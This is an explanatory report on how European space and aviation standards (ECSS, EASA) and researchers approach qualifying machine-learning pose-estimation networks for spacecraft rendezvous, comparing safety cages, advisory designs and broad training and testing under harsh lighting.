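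ECSS sorts software into categories A to D by how much harm a failure could cause and whether something else could prevent that harm. Software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to category A if nothing compensates for it, and the handbook does not cover category A. In its rendezvous example, ECSS treats a collision with the target as catastrophic. The handbook therefore does not cover rendezvous software whose failure could cause a collision if nothing else could prevent it.

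A pose network for such an approach can move down to category B if hardware, an operating procedure or other software provides a suitable safeguard. A software safeguard must itself meet category A. The handbook excludes learned software at that level, so it provides no way to approve a learned monitor as the only protection against a collision. ECSS also generally advises, "Do not mitigate ML [machine learning] with more ML".

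A binding standard may follow the handbook. A chart from ECSS (2025) lists a standard on engineering, verifying and validating machine learning software among those in production or planned. ESA, Airbus Defence and Space and the Polish company KP Labs are also developing test methods intended to extend the handbook, and vision-based navigation is one of their three trial applications.

### Guidance from aviation and NASA

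The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has no authority over spacecraft, but ECSS borrows many of its definitions. EASA's guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with one (Level 2). A spacecraft that docks on its own is closer to Level 3, the category for more autonomous machines.

According to Dario and colleagues, EASA recommends collecting or generating training data that represents the operational design domain, and stresses monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs during use.

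Turning a list of operating conditions into requirements for images is harder. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from DLR, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step. For the runway detector, limits on the aircraft's position determine where the runway should appear in the image and how large it should be. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work that used this geometry to check whether a dataset of landing images covered the design domain. The same approach works for a satellite's pose, but it cannot predict how crinkled foil will reflect sunlight.

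EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07 for comment. The proposal responds to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

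NASA had no finished equivalent when ECSS published its handbook. ECSS wrote that ESA and other space agencies still lacked final standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. The Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit that advises on space programmes, has a framework for trusted AI in "high consequence environments". Banerjee and colleagues cite it as the kind of framework needed to keep a model trustworthy throughout a mission.

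### Qualifying the network within a narrow domain

ECSS favours surrounding the network with a safety cage, meaning rules and backups that block its output or take over before the system reaches a dangerous state. In the rendezvous example, a Kalman filter calculates plausible limits for the distance to the target. If the network's estimate falls outside those limits, the software raises an alarm, and the craft either falls back on its other sensors or moves away to avoid a collision.

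The main advantage of this approach is that engineers don't have to predict the network's output for every possible image. They can test the network thoroughly in a limited set of conditions and inspect the simpler software around it with established methods. The approach also suits rendezvous because a spacecraft on a passively safe path can stop using the network without immediate danger.

A mathematical proof would be stronger, but current proof methods are not ready to replace the cage. They can sometimes show that a network's output stays within a safe range for every input in a defined set, such as all images within two brightness levels of a given photograph. A flare changes thousands of pixels by far more than that, and the calculations become difficult even for small networks. ECSS expects that better methods will eventually allow some learned functions to operate without a cage.

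An image can satisfy every limit the craft can check and still be unlike the images the network was trained on. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot completely specify the operating conditions. A narrower range of operating conditions reduces surprises, but it can also leave too few opportunities to dock.

The cage can also depend on the network it is supposed to check. If the Kalman filter gets all its measurements from the network, the cage can miss a slowly growing error. An independent range sensor would make the rendezvous example much more convincing, but it would not protect against a wrong orientation estimate, which matters when the craft has to reach a particular docking port.

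### Keeping the network advisory

In this arrangement, a conventional method provides the measurements used to steer the craft, and the network checks them or supplies a first guess. ECSS describes a related design for a Moon landing that uses both a learned and a conventional method to estimate the distance to the surface. A third component weights the two estimates, relying more on the conventional method as the lander descends because that method is more robust, though less precise.

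EASA's 2026 paper on its approach to AI offers some support for this position. EASA argues that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need qualification if the organisation fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. The same reasoning would allow a spacecraft to carry a network whose behaviour has not been proven in every kind of light, as long as a wrong answer could not affect the thrusters.

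The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, also argues against "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people can't understand or track.

This position is only as safe as the conventional method, which usually uses the same camera. Software that matches edges to a 3D model can mistake the border of a clipped reflection for the edge of a panel, and it finds no edges in a black shadow. If two methods each fail on 1% of images independently, both fail together on 0.01%. But if flare makes both fail on 0.5% of images, they fail together at least 50 times as often.

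Flight experience gives this concern only a little support. Polar lighting may have degraded Athena's crater tracking, but faulty range finders better explain its failed landing. Seeker's team proposed removing the conventional outline-tracing step. Neither case is a controlled comparison of conventional and learned methods under harsh light. Running both kinds of method on the sunlamp photographs would provide much better evidence.

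A disagreement between the two methods can warn of an error, but the spacecraft still has to select which result to use. If it always uses the conventional method's result, the network cannot help in the difficult conditions it was added to handle. A different kind of sensor makes a better check. Park and D'Amico note that lidar measures distance accurately at long range but needs more power, mass and space than a single camera. Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, but beyond close range they have to be far apart and carefully calibrated.

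### Relying on broad training and testing

Park and D'Amico argue most directly for building robustness into the network. They call their network, SPNv3, "flight-ready" and report that it takes at most 40 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Nano. A mid-sized version, trained only on renderings, would have won the lightbox category of the 2021 competition, though Church and Nikolian's later results are better.

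Unlike a monitor, a more accurate network keeps supplying useful measurements in difficult light, so the craft has to abandon fewer approaches. It also helps the navigation filter settle on a correct estimate at the start.

If new networks keep doing well on mockups, cameras and lamps that their designers have never seen, engineers will have increasingly good reason to expect good results on the next unfamiliar setup. A mission could add to this evidence with a sealed test, in which an independent team chooses the conditions after the designers have frozen the network.

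Even a sealed test would leave out conditions that nobody thought of. Park and D'Amico say that the lack of access to space makes it difficult to verify before launch that a network has overcome the synthetic-to-real gap. Their full plan therefore adds an adaptive navigation filter and further training in orbit.
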